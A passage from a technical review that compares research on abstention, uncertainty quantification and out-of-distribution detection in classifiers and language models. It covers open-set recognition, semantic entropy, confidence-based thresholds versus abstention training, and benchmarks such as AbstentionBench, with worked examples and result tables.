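|---|---|---|
| Error rate of at most 15% | 7 | 1 |
| Coverage of at least 80% | 9 | 2 |
| Lowest cost, if a refusal costs 0.1 and a mistake costs 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest cost, if a refusal costs 0.4 and a mistake costs 1 | 7 | 1 |

The confidence scores are the same in every row, but the system answers three, seven or nine photographs.

Joint training is also largely the territory of the abstention reviews. Hasan and colleagues found more than thirty loss functions in their papers and describe those that directly involve rejection. One trains a predictor and a separate rejector g together, accepting an input when g(x) > 0:

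L = max{0, g(x) + ℓ, b · (1 − g(x))}

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss, and b sets the penalty for rejecting. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average of L is lowest at a positive g only if the probability of a mistake is below b/(1 + b). Setting b = 0.25 therefore has the same effect as a loss of 0.2 for abstaining in Chow's rule. Another method in the review learns the coverage during training, so the user does not have to choose it by trial and error.

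Learning to defer takes account of the person who receives the rejected cases. Suppose a network has a 20% chance of misreading one scan and a 10% chance of misreading another, while a radiologist's chances are 30% and 2%. An ordinary abstaining classifier would hand over the first scan before the second, but only handing over the second reduces the chance of a mistake. Even if the radiologist's time is counted as equivalent to a 5% chance of error, the second scan is worth handing over, since 2% + 5% is less than 10%.

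Ruggieri and Pugnana explain that the person may also have information the network lacks, such as further test results. A network trained to do well on every input may work poorly in combination with the person, because part of its training goes toward cases the person would handle better. Training the two parts of the system together requires examples of the person's decisions, which are usually available for only a small sample of cases.

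The table compares where the reviews give each topic substantial room and where they mention it briefly.

| Topic | Abstention reviews | UQ reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating the posterior | Brief: Hasan and colleagues, who list dropout scores | Substantial: Gawlikowski and colleagues, He and colleagues, Gillis and Trappenberg |
| Full and cheap ensembles | Not a main topic | Substantial: Gillis and Trappenberg; brief: He and colleagues |
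| Evidential networks | Not a main topic | Substantial: He and colleagues, Gillis and Trappenberg |
| Measures of disagreement | Brief: Hendrickx and colleagues | Substantial: Gillis and Trappenberg; brief: He and colleagues |
| Regression | Brief: Hendrickx and colleagues, Ruggieri and Pugnana | Substantial: He and colleagues; brief: Gillis and Trappenberg |
| Segmentation | Not a main topic | Substantial: He and colleagues |
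| Active learning | Not a main topic | Substantial: He and colleagues; brief: Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Gawlikowski and colleagues, Gillis and Trappenberg |
| Rejection costs | Substantial: Ruggieri and Pugnana; also in Hasan and colleagues | Not a main topic |
| Joint training of predictor and rejector | Substantial: all three | Not a main topic |
| Choosing a threshold | Substantial: Hasan and colleagues, Ruggieri and Pugnana | Brief: Gillis and Trappenberg |
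| Handing cases to people | Substantial: Ruggieri and Pugnana | Brief: Gawlikowski and colleagues, He and colleagues |
| Conformal prediction | Ruggieri and Pugnana | Hüllermeier and Waegeman, He and colleagues, Gillis and Trappenberg |

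## What do reviews of out-of-distribution detection cover that reviews of abstention do not?

Reviews of OOD detection also cover systems that only judge whether an input is familiar, related problems such as finding faulty products, and ways to use unfamiliar inputs after finding them. They cover these topics because OOD detection, unlike abstention, does not require a predictor whose answer the system can withhold.

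*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains how five such problems are related. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes individual methods in mathematical detail and compares several experimentally. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by whether an engineer controls the training, has to use an already trained network, or starts from a large pretrained model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) revises the five-problem framework for models that connect images with text.

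### Five related tasks

Four questions separate the tasks in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*:

- Is the system looking for a covariate shift or a semantic shift?
- Is there one known class or several?
- Must the system also classify inputs from the known classes?
- Does it judge new inputs after training, or does it receive the whole collection at once?

| Task | Shift | Known classes | Classifies them? | Example |
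|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | Covariate | Treated as one | No | Find scratched bottles on a production line |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | Semantic | One | No | Learn what cats look like and flag everything else |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One or several | No | Learn cats and dogs, flag a fox and keep it for study |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Name cats and dogs, and flag a fox from the same photo collection |
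| OOD detection | Usually semantic | Several | Usually | Name cats and dogs, and flag an aeroplane from another collection |
| Outlier detection | Either | The majority counts as familiar | No | Find the few aeroplanes in a folder of cat photographs |

Only outlier detection methods receive the whole dataset at once. Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection are formally the same problem, but "anomaly" usually suggests an error or a fraud, while "novelty" suggests something that may be worth learning from.

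The reviews disagree about whether the training data for anomaly detection can contain anomalies. According to *A Unified Survey*, it may contain some, whereas novelty detection starts from clean data. Lu and colleagues write that anomaly detectors are typically trained only on normal examples.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection also address essentially the same problem, but researchers test them differently. In open-set recognition, they usually divide the classes of one data set into known and unknown ones, while in OOD detection they take the unfamiliar images from other data sets. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, so outlier exposure is acceptable in OOD detection but not in open-set recognition.

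*A Unified Survey* gives a formula for how "open" a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 · training classes / (training classes + test classes))

Openness is 0.13 when a model is trained on six of the ten handwritten digits and tested on all ten, and 0.57 when it is trained on 20 of 200 classes and tested on all 200. In the 200-class test, 90% of the images are unfamiliar if the classes are equally common. The survey describes OOD tests as having fewer unfamiliar images than familiar ones, although some of the OpenOOD tests discussed earlier have more. Results that depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs are therefore hard to compare between the fields.

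### Open-set recognition

The theory of open-set recognition uses a quantity that differs from selective risk. Open space is the part of the input space that is far from the known classes, and open-space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in it:

open-space risk = accepted volume in open space / total accepted volume

In the earlier one-dimensional example, all training inputs lay between −3 and 3. Suppose possible inputs range from −20 to 20 and everything outside the training range counts as open space. A classifier that answers everywhere has an open-space risk of 34/40, or 0.85. If it answers only between −4 and 4, the risk is 2/8, or 0.25.

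Selective risk averages over the inputs that occur in use, whereas open-space risk measures volume regardless of how common the inputs are, so it doesn't require knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. But open-space risk may have little to do with the number of mistakes, since inputs from most of the open space may never occur in practice. A system could also reduce open-space risk to zero by accepting only a tiny region around one training example, so open-set methods have to control errors on known classes as well.

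OpenMax, an early open-set method for neural networks, adds an "unknown" class to a trained classifier. It records the average logits of each known class and how far correctly classified training examples lie from that average. For a new input, it gives each of the leading classes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which is low if the input is unusually far from that class. It then multiplies each logit vᵢ by its weight and moves the rest to the unknown class:

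new vᵢ = wᵢvᵢ

v_unknown = Σ vᵢ(1 − wᵢ)

Suppose a picture of an aeroplane gets logits of 10 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9997. If the weights are 0.3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the new logits are 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 7 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 98%, so the system rejects the picture.

OpenMax also rejects an input if its highest probability is below a chosen minimum. If a blurred image has logits of 5 for each of two animals and weights of 1, each animal gets a probability of about 0.5, so a minimum of 0.6 would reject the image. OpenMax therefore does both novelty and ambiguity rejection, though it belongs to the open-set literature.

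Specialized open-set methods may not be necessary. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites research in which a good ordinary classifier performed about as well as the best open-set methods of the time.

### Detection without a classifier

A system that only has to recognise familiar inputs does not need class labels. One option is to enclose the training examples in the smallest possible sphere and reject whatever falls outside it. Support vector data description does this by minimising

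R² + C Σ ξᵢ

where R is the sphere's radius, ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside, and C sets the penalty for leaving examples out. Deep SVDD uses a neural network to compute the features in which the sphere is drawn. This creates an unwanted solution, because the network can shrink the sphere to nothing by mapping every input to the same point, aeroplanes included. *A Unified Survey* reports that this can happen when training goes on for too long.

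Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild those well and others badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as the score.

Both expectations can fail. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a copy shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person but differs at every pixel. An autoencoder may also learn to copy images so well that it rebuilds unfamiliar ones too. Mem-AE addresses this by storing typical patterns from the training images and rebuilding every input from a few of them. Newer methods add noise to an image and use a diffusion model to restore it, or hide part of the image and fill in the gap.

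Other methods create a training task from unlabelled images. For example, a network trained to recognise how familiar photographs are rotated will probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. For outlier detection, an isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits (four instead of twelve in one illustration).

These methods work where no classes exist, such as on a production line that makes only one product. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that generative models often perform worse than classifier-based methods when labels are available. Using a separate detector also means maintaining two models.

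### Synthetic outliers and adaptation

Outlier exposure needs a collection of unfamiliar images, but engineers can generate artificial outliers. Early methods generated whole images, which is difficult for anything more complex than handwritten characters. VOS generates features instead. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class, draws points from the low-probability outer regions, and trains the network to give those points a different energy score from the familiar ones. VOS can also score each object in a photograph separately, which helps when a street scene contains both familiar cars and an unfamiliar animal.

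Another method starts from a training image and looks for a similar image that the classifier does not confidently assign to any known class. Such images help the network learn a tighter boundary around the known classes. They are less likely to help with an image of an aeroplane whose features already fall in the middle of those of cat images.

A detector can also change after deployment. Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that update the network from methods that adjust only the score. AdaOOD adjusts only the score, by comparing each new input with a memory bank of stored examples. Such methods can be used in security-sensitive systems where engineers are not allowed to modify the network.

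Adaptation could help when a hospital buys a new scanner, but early errors may affect later decisions. If the system wrongly stores several foxes as familiar, it may accept the next fox more readily. The error-rate guarantees described earlier require a fixed score and threshold, so they do not automatically apply to a detector that keeps changing.

### Near, far and contaminated benchmarks

The reviews also examine whether OOD tests measure what researchers intend. Lu and colleagues themselves define near and far OOD inconsistently, by the degree of covariate shift in one place and by how distinct the classes are in another.

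A detector may succeed by responding to how researchers prepared the images. *A Unified Survey* tests a network trained on CIFAR-100 with unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scene images. Researchers can crop or shrink these larger images to match CIFAR-100's 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Mahalanobis | MSP after outlier exposure |
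|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.863 | 0.578 | 0.957 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.746 | 0.876 | 0.760 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.856 | 0.544 | 0.976 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.756 | 0.901 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.751 | 0.710 | 0.754 |

MSP does much better than the Mahalanobis score on cropped images but much worse on shrunk images from the same collections, so a researcher could reverse the ranking by changing how the images are prepared.

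The survey concludes that only outlier exposure works on both near and far OOD images. That fits its results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 0.878 to 0.933. But the last row of the table shows almost no gain when the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD images come from CIFAR-10.

Some tests are so easy that a detector can pass them without recognising objects. The survey describes a simple model that learned only the distribution of pixel values in CIFAR-10. It detected shrunk LSUN images with an average precision of 99.7%, where 100% is a perfect ranking. On another version of LSUN, its average precision was 58%, because those images had similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 but less variation.

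Benchmarks with few classes can also miss problems that appear with more classes. In an ImageNet experiment reported by the survey, the share of OOD images that MSP wrongly accepted rose from 17% with 50 known classes to 77% with 1,000. One remedy, MOS, divides the classes into groups and adds an "others" class to each. It treats an image as likely to be OOD if the image is classified as "others" in every group.

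Contamination is a more basic error. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that some of the OOD collections in Hendrycks and Gimpel's early tests may have contained images of the known classes. Suppose a share c of the "unfamiliar" images are really familiar and get scores like other familiar images. The measured AUROC is then

(1 − c) · true AUROC + c/2

If c is 10%, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1. Its FPR95 is 9.5% instead of 0%, because the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images wrongly labelled as OOD. A worse detector could score better by rejecting those images for their style. Images used for outlier exposure need the same care, because a network trained on cats mislabelled as OOD learns to make low-confidence predictions for cats.

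Removing known classes leaves open how a detector should treat known classes that look different. Full-spectrum OOD detection addresses this by adding corrupted photographs and drawings of known classes to the test. The system has to classify these correctly while still rejecting new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also cites work on both coping with shifted inputs and detecting them.

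### After detection

Abstention reviews consider passing a rejected input to a person or another model, and OOD reviews also consider learning from it. Novelty discovery, for example, tries to sort a collection of unlabelled inputs into new classes. Unlike in outlier detection, new classes may make up most of the collection, so the method cannot assume that most inputs are familiar.

In open-world recognition, rejected pictures are labelled repeatedly for as long as the system is in use, and the system must learn each new class without a long interruption. A network trained only on the new pictures could forget its old classes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The threshold for rejection would also need to change, because the system should name aeroplanes once they are a known class.

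Researchers use outlier detection for a different purpose, to clean data before training. They can then judge a detector by how well a classifier trained on the cleaned data performs, without labeling each example as an outlier or not.

### Classes named but never trained on

CLIP changed out-of-distribution detection because its users only have to name the classes. If a user types "cat" and "dog", CLIP compares each photograph with both names. This user would want to reject a photograph of an aeroplane, but CLIP's training data may include thousands of aeroplanes, so "unlike the training data" no longer describes what the user wants to reject.

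Miyai and colleagues therefore define OOD inputs for CLIP as those that belong to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of the training data. If a user lists only cats and dogs, an aeroplane is OOD until the user adds "aeroplane" to the list. A cartoon cat is in-distribution for the same user, whether or not CLIP's training data included cartoons.

Miyai and colleagues argue that the older definitions cannot describe this task. They are right about the definition based on the training distribution. But *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* also defines out-of-distribution inputs more broadly, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The second half of that definition arguably still fits, if it means that the user does not want the model to generalize.

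Maximum concept matching (MCM), a standard baseline for CLIP, resembles MSP. If sᵢ is the similarity between the image and class name i, the score is

maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ is a temperature. The table uses made-up similarities and τ = 0.1. Its last column shows what happens if we also include "aeroplane" as a name to reject.

| Photograph | Similarity to "cat", "dog", "aeroplane" | MCM with "cat" and "dog" | Combined probability of "cat" and "dog" with all three names |
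|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Cat and dog together | 0.29, 0.29, 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplane | 0.16, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

MCM gives the aeroplane a slightly higher confidence score than the photograph of both animals. Like MSP, it therefore fails to separate ambiguity from novelty. Adding a name for the unfamiliar class fixes this. But taking that name from the OOD classes in the test would be cheating, since a real user does not know which unfamiliar classes will appear. NegLabel instead searches a large vocabulary for words unlike the known classes, and EOE uses a language model to suggest possible unfamiliar classes.

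Lu and colleagues compare published results of methods for distinguishing ImageNet classes from four out-of-distribution collections. None of these methods used images of the ImageNet classes except NegPrompt, which used a few.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.908 | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 25.4% |
| CSP | 0.958 | 17.5% |
| AdaNeg | 0.967 | 18.9% |
| NegPrompt | 0.948 | 23.0% |

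CSP and AdaNeg also use additional names. The best results in Lu and colleagues' table come from methods that use no training images, although they write that methods using a few are often better. Miyai and colleagues note that the four OOD collections are fairly easy to tell apart from ImageNet, and they recommend harder tests that divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown ones.

Researchers in open-set recognition have traditionally tested their methods this way, and Miyai and colleagues conclude that the field has merged into OOD detection. They searched leading conferences and journals up to June 2024 and found 13 papers that used vision-language models for OOD detection and none that used them for open-set recognition. These counts show which name researchers were using for work with vision-language models, but they are little evidence about open-set research that did not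 use such models.

### What the OOD reviews leave out

The OOD reviews cover mistakes on familiar inputs only briefly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* has one paragraph on learning with rejection. Lu and colleagues have one on selective classification and one on misclassification detection, and treat both as problems within the training distribution. This leaves out the work on rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together. Some newer reviews do cite that work, such as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), which cites Xia and Bouganis' paper on selective classification with OOD data.

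The lists of measures in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and in Lu and colleagues' review do not name selective risk or coverage. FPR95 fixes the coverage of familiar inputs at 95%, but it does not take into account which 5% the system refuses. Suppose a system refuses 50 of 1,000 familiar images, and its classifier is right on 800 of the 1,000. FPR95 can be the same whether the refused images are all mistakes or all correct answers, but the error rate among the accepted images is 150/950, or 16%, in the first case and 200/950, or 21%, in the second.

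Some open-set methods do consider the cost of refusing good inputs. C2AE, which *A Unified Survey* describes, tries to rebuild an image once for each known class and rejects it if even the best copy is poor. It chooses the threshold that minimises

(1 − p) · P(reject | known) + p · P(accept | unknown)

where p is the expected share of unknown inputs. One threshold might reject 5% of known inputs and accept 40% of unknown ones, while a stricter one rejects 20% and accepts 10%. With p = 0.1, the total error is 8.5% for the looser threshold and 19% for the stricter one. With p = 0.5, the stricter threshold is better, at 15% compared with 22.5%.

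This is close to the reasoning behind Chow's rule, but it counts every rejected known input as an error, even one the classifier would have misclassified. It also requires knowing the error rate on unknown inputs in advance. C2AE estimates that rate by reconstructing familiar images with the wrong class label, and the reconstructions may not resemble a real aeroplane.

### The same ideas under different names

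Much of the overlap between the two literatures is hard to see because they use different terms.

| Idea | Abstention literature | OOD literature |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse inputs unlike the training data | Novelty rejection | Novelty detection, OOD detection |
| Classify known classes and refuse new ones | Classification with novelty rejection | Open-set recognition |
| Refuse likely mistakes on known classes | Ambiguity rejection, selective classification | Misclassification detection |
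| Share of familiar inputs accepted | Coverage | True-positive rate |
| Extra output for refusals | Reject class | Unknown, background or abstention class |

Methods for abstention and OOD detection can be very similar. A network can learn to use the extra output for examples that are hard for it to classify, or for a collection of outliers. In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues cite a paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues that presents abstention as a simple baseline for OOD detection.

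Some of the applications that Lu and colleagues list could also appear in an abstention review. IDx-DR, an approved medical system, rejects poor-quality images and leaves them to human experts. Tesla's "Shadow Mode" collects cases where the car's predictions differ from the driver's actions. Lu and colleagues call these cases OOD samples, but disagreement with the driver is better evidence of a mistake than of an OOD input, because mistakes can also happen on ordinary roads.

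Miyai and colleagues describe unsolvable problem detection, a task even closer to abstention, as the next stage of OOD detection. A model receives an image and a multiple-choice question, and should withhold its answer if the question has no valid one. The correct option may be missing, all the options may be irrelevant, or the question may not fit the image. In tests from 2024, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM failed completely to withhold answers. GPT-4V did better but still fell short of the best possible score.

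The main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of question pairs for which the model answers the normal version correctly and declines the unsolvable version. If a model answers 80% of the normal questions correctly and declines 50% of the unsolvable ones, its dual accuracy is between 30% and 50%. A model that always answers or always refuses scores zero.

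## Do the three problems stay separate in language models?

Abstention, UQ and OOD detection remain different problems in language models, but each is harder to define than for an image classifier. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of whether the answer is right. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and seldom disclose all of it, so outsiders cannot tell which questions are in-distribution. A language model also needs no separate reject option, because it can generate the text "I don't know".

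### Semantic entropy

If we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, it may reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and eight other versions of the same answer. Counted as ten different texts, these have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the same as ten contradictory answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed, counts meanings instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compute it in three steps:

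1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

| Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 0 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

The score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so in the second row it is 0.90 whether the model replies "Canberra" or "Sydney". A high score does not show why the answers differ. The model may not know the answer, or the question may be ambiguous. For example, if a user asks "Who won the World Cup?", asking which year they mean would be better than refusing.

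Sampling ten extra answers takes a lot of computation. Scores that need less include the average log-probability of the words in the answer and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" rather than "False" when it judges its own answer. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether the answer is right.

### Stated confidence

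A user can also ask the model how confident it is, even when the developer does not reveal any probabilities. But the model generates this number as text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often such answers are right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question, and one in which fine-tuning improved it.

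Stated confidence can also be too coarse for choosing a threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about images and documents, treats an answer as an abstention if the model rates its confidence at 3 or lower. The paper chose 3 because it worked best on its two data sets among thresholds from 1 to 4. With so few levels, many answers get the same rating, so a user cannot set coverage precisely.

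Training can make the number more meaningful. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe a method called RLCR that rewards a model by

correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.27. The second term is a form of the Brier score, so honest confidence earns the most.

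### What counts as out-of-distribution

Researchers and users may describe several kinds of question as outside a language model's training, but only some of them involve a distribution shift.

| Question | Is it a distribution shift? |
|---|---|
| On a topic missing from the fine-tuning data | Yes, relative to that data, though the original training text may cover the topic |
| About a very rare or invented thing | Probably |
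| About something that changed after the training cutoff | The answer has changed, but the question may be familiar |
| With no known answer | Not necessarily, since people often discuss such questions |
| Based on a false premise | Not necessarily, since people often ask such questions |

Arora and colleagues, for example, train a model on mathematics and then describe a test of history and medicine questions as out-of-distribution. That is accurate for the last stage of training, but the model had almost certainly read about history and medicine before then.

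An election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?", but the question remains just as ordinary. Because the inputs have not changed, this is neither a covariate shift nor a semantic shift, and a detector that uses only the question cannot detect it. Questions about a newly founded company are different because they contain a name that was not in the model's training data.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it contains the kind of density model that an image classifier lacks. However, each extra word lowers a question's probability. A long question about a familiar country can therefore be less probable than a short one about an invented country.

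*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, so it does not require knowledge of their training data. It reports that a model's behaviour on these questions reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real concepts. This is useful because inventing a concept is easier than proving that a real one is rare in undisclosed training data.

### Consistent answers to faulty questions

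Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. Asked when she won her third, a model might reply "1911" in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then zero, and the question resembles many others about her, so neither an uncertainty score nor an OOD score gives a reason to withhold the answer. The best reply would correct the premise. Both scores can also miss a wrong answer that repeats a common misconception or that became outdated after the training cutoff.

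*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measures how well various signals separate sound questions from faulty ones in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It uses two tests. SelfAware mixes answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer, and CREPE consists of real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models.

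| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | – | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Confidence was much better at separating right from wrong answers on the answerable SelfAware questions, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84. But confidence scores were similar for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions. The probe's near-perfect result on SelfAware is misleading, because a classifier given only the question's words reached 0.87. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the probe did only moderately well, but still better than everything the models expressed in their output.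 *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, and larger models may assess themselves better.

When instructed to look for false premises, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the probe scored as doubtful, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the share of challenges that are justified rises only from 56% to 75% if half the questions are faulty, and from 30% to 50% if a quarter are, as in CREPE.

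Wagner also tried answering only when the probe and the confidence score each passed a threshold. The aim was to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the test set had only 16 right answers. Using both thresholds kept 12 of them (75%), while using confidence alone kept 5 (31%). The result still agrees with the earlier finding that a system needs two quantities to reject two kinds of input, although here the second quantity is answerability and not familiarity.

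### Thresholding a score or training a model to decline

A system can withhold answers by applying a threshold to a confidence score, or developers can train the model itself to decline. Many developers do the latter with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn high rewards. In TruthRL, one such method, the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Since 0 is halfway between the other two rewards, by Chow's rule the model should decline when its chance of being right is below 50%.

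A model can give fewer wrong answers by declining more often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and 24% correctly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and 22% correctly. The newer model therefore declined about half of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Among the questions each model answered, the error rate fell less sharply, from 76% to 54%. The newer model lost few right answers, so its choice of which questions to decline was far better than chance, but the comparison does not show whether a confidence threshold on o4-mini would have done as well.

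Zhang and colleagues make the comparison fair by giving both approaches the same coverage φ. They then split the selective risk into parts:

risk = r₀/φ − G_ans − ((1 − φ)/φ) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong.

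For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and withholds 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong. It then makes 160 mistakes in 700 answers, a risk of 23%. A second model withholds answers equally well, but its training also corrected 40 more answers than it made wrong, so its risk is 120/700, or 17%. Both models have a G_dis of 80%, and the difference in risk comes entirely from G_ans.

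Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The averages are as follows.

| Method | G_ans | G_dis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average log-probability | 0% | 59.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0% | 74.8% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |

On average, TruthRL had a lower risk than any of the thresholds, but a threshold on semantic entropy chose which questions to decline about as well as TruthRL did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent advantage of abstention training comes largely from answering questions better. *Towards Better Selective Classification* had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

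The two parts overlap somewhat, because a corrected answer counts towards G_ans only if the model gives it. If a model declines the questions it would still get wrong and answers those it has learned to get right, its gain in G_ans comes partly from skill at abstaining.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS, trains each model only to answer correctly and then applies a threshold. They compared it with three forms of abstention training: TruthRL; UCPO, which adjusts the reward for declining during training; and R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say whether it is sure. Each row of the table compares the methods' average risk at equal coverage. The number after TruthRL is the reward for declining.

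| Abstention training | Its own risk | Threshold on the starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy reduced the risk of thresholding in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average. TAPS with a probe had the lowest average risk in every row, but its advantage over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. Its risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's on that model and 0.30 points higher on the other two. The results are therefore better evidence that abstention training adds little than that TAPS is superior.

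Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right from wrong answers, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe refitted after training was much less affected, but it needs answers already marked right or wrong. All three data sets consist of questions with known answers, so the results do not show which approach would handle false premises better.

A threshold gives clearly better control over coverage than TruthRL does. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining should make TruthRL decline when its chance of being right is below 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. But coverage differed by less than five percentage points among the three versions in eight of nine settings. Engineers can add a threshold to TruthRL, but this can only lower coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines. On Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS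 at low coverage, so training a model to decline may still have some value there.

Arora and colleagues obtained more control by training one model with five instructions, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. Instead of the average reward, their method maximises

(1 − v) · ln P(right) + v · ln(1 − P(wrong))

where v is higher for more cautious instructions. Ordinary training on average reward sometimes produced a model that always declined. Once this happens, the model almost never samples a right answer from which it could learn, whereas the first logarithm heavily penalises a very low chance of being right.

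On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The method also gave more right answers at a lower error rate than a threshold on RLCR's stated confidence. But the two methods used separately trained models, so the comparison does not show whether the advantage came from better answers or better refusals. The comparison also did not include a threshold on semantic entropy or a probe.

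The formula also differs from Chow's rule. With v = 0.8, a model that solves a problem in half its attempts does best by attempting it 40% of the time, whereas under the corresponding version of Chow's rule it would always decline.

The case for training a model to decline is stronger when declining takes several steps. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where the safe alternative to finishing the puzzle is to keep avoiding mines until the turns run out. A confidence threshold on a single answer does not directly provide such a strategy. With a reward for playing safe, the model hit a mine in 6.0% of games, compared with 17.0% without the reward, and finished 77.4% of puzzles, compared with 67.4%.

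### AbstentionBench and later tests

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions, covering six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks necessary information
- the user's intention is unclear

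Some of the questions are mathematics or science problems with the information before the final question deleted. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing and giving a partial answer with caveats. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

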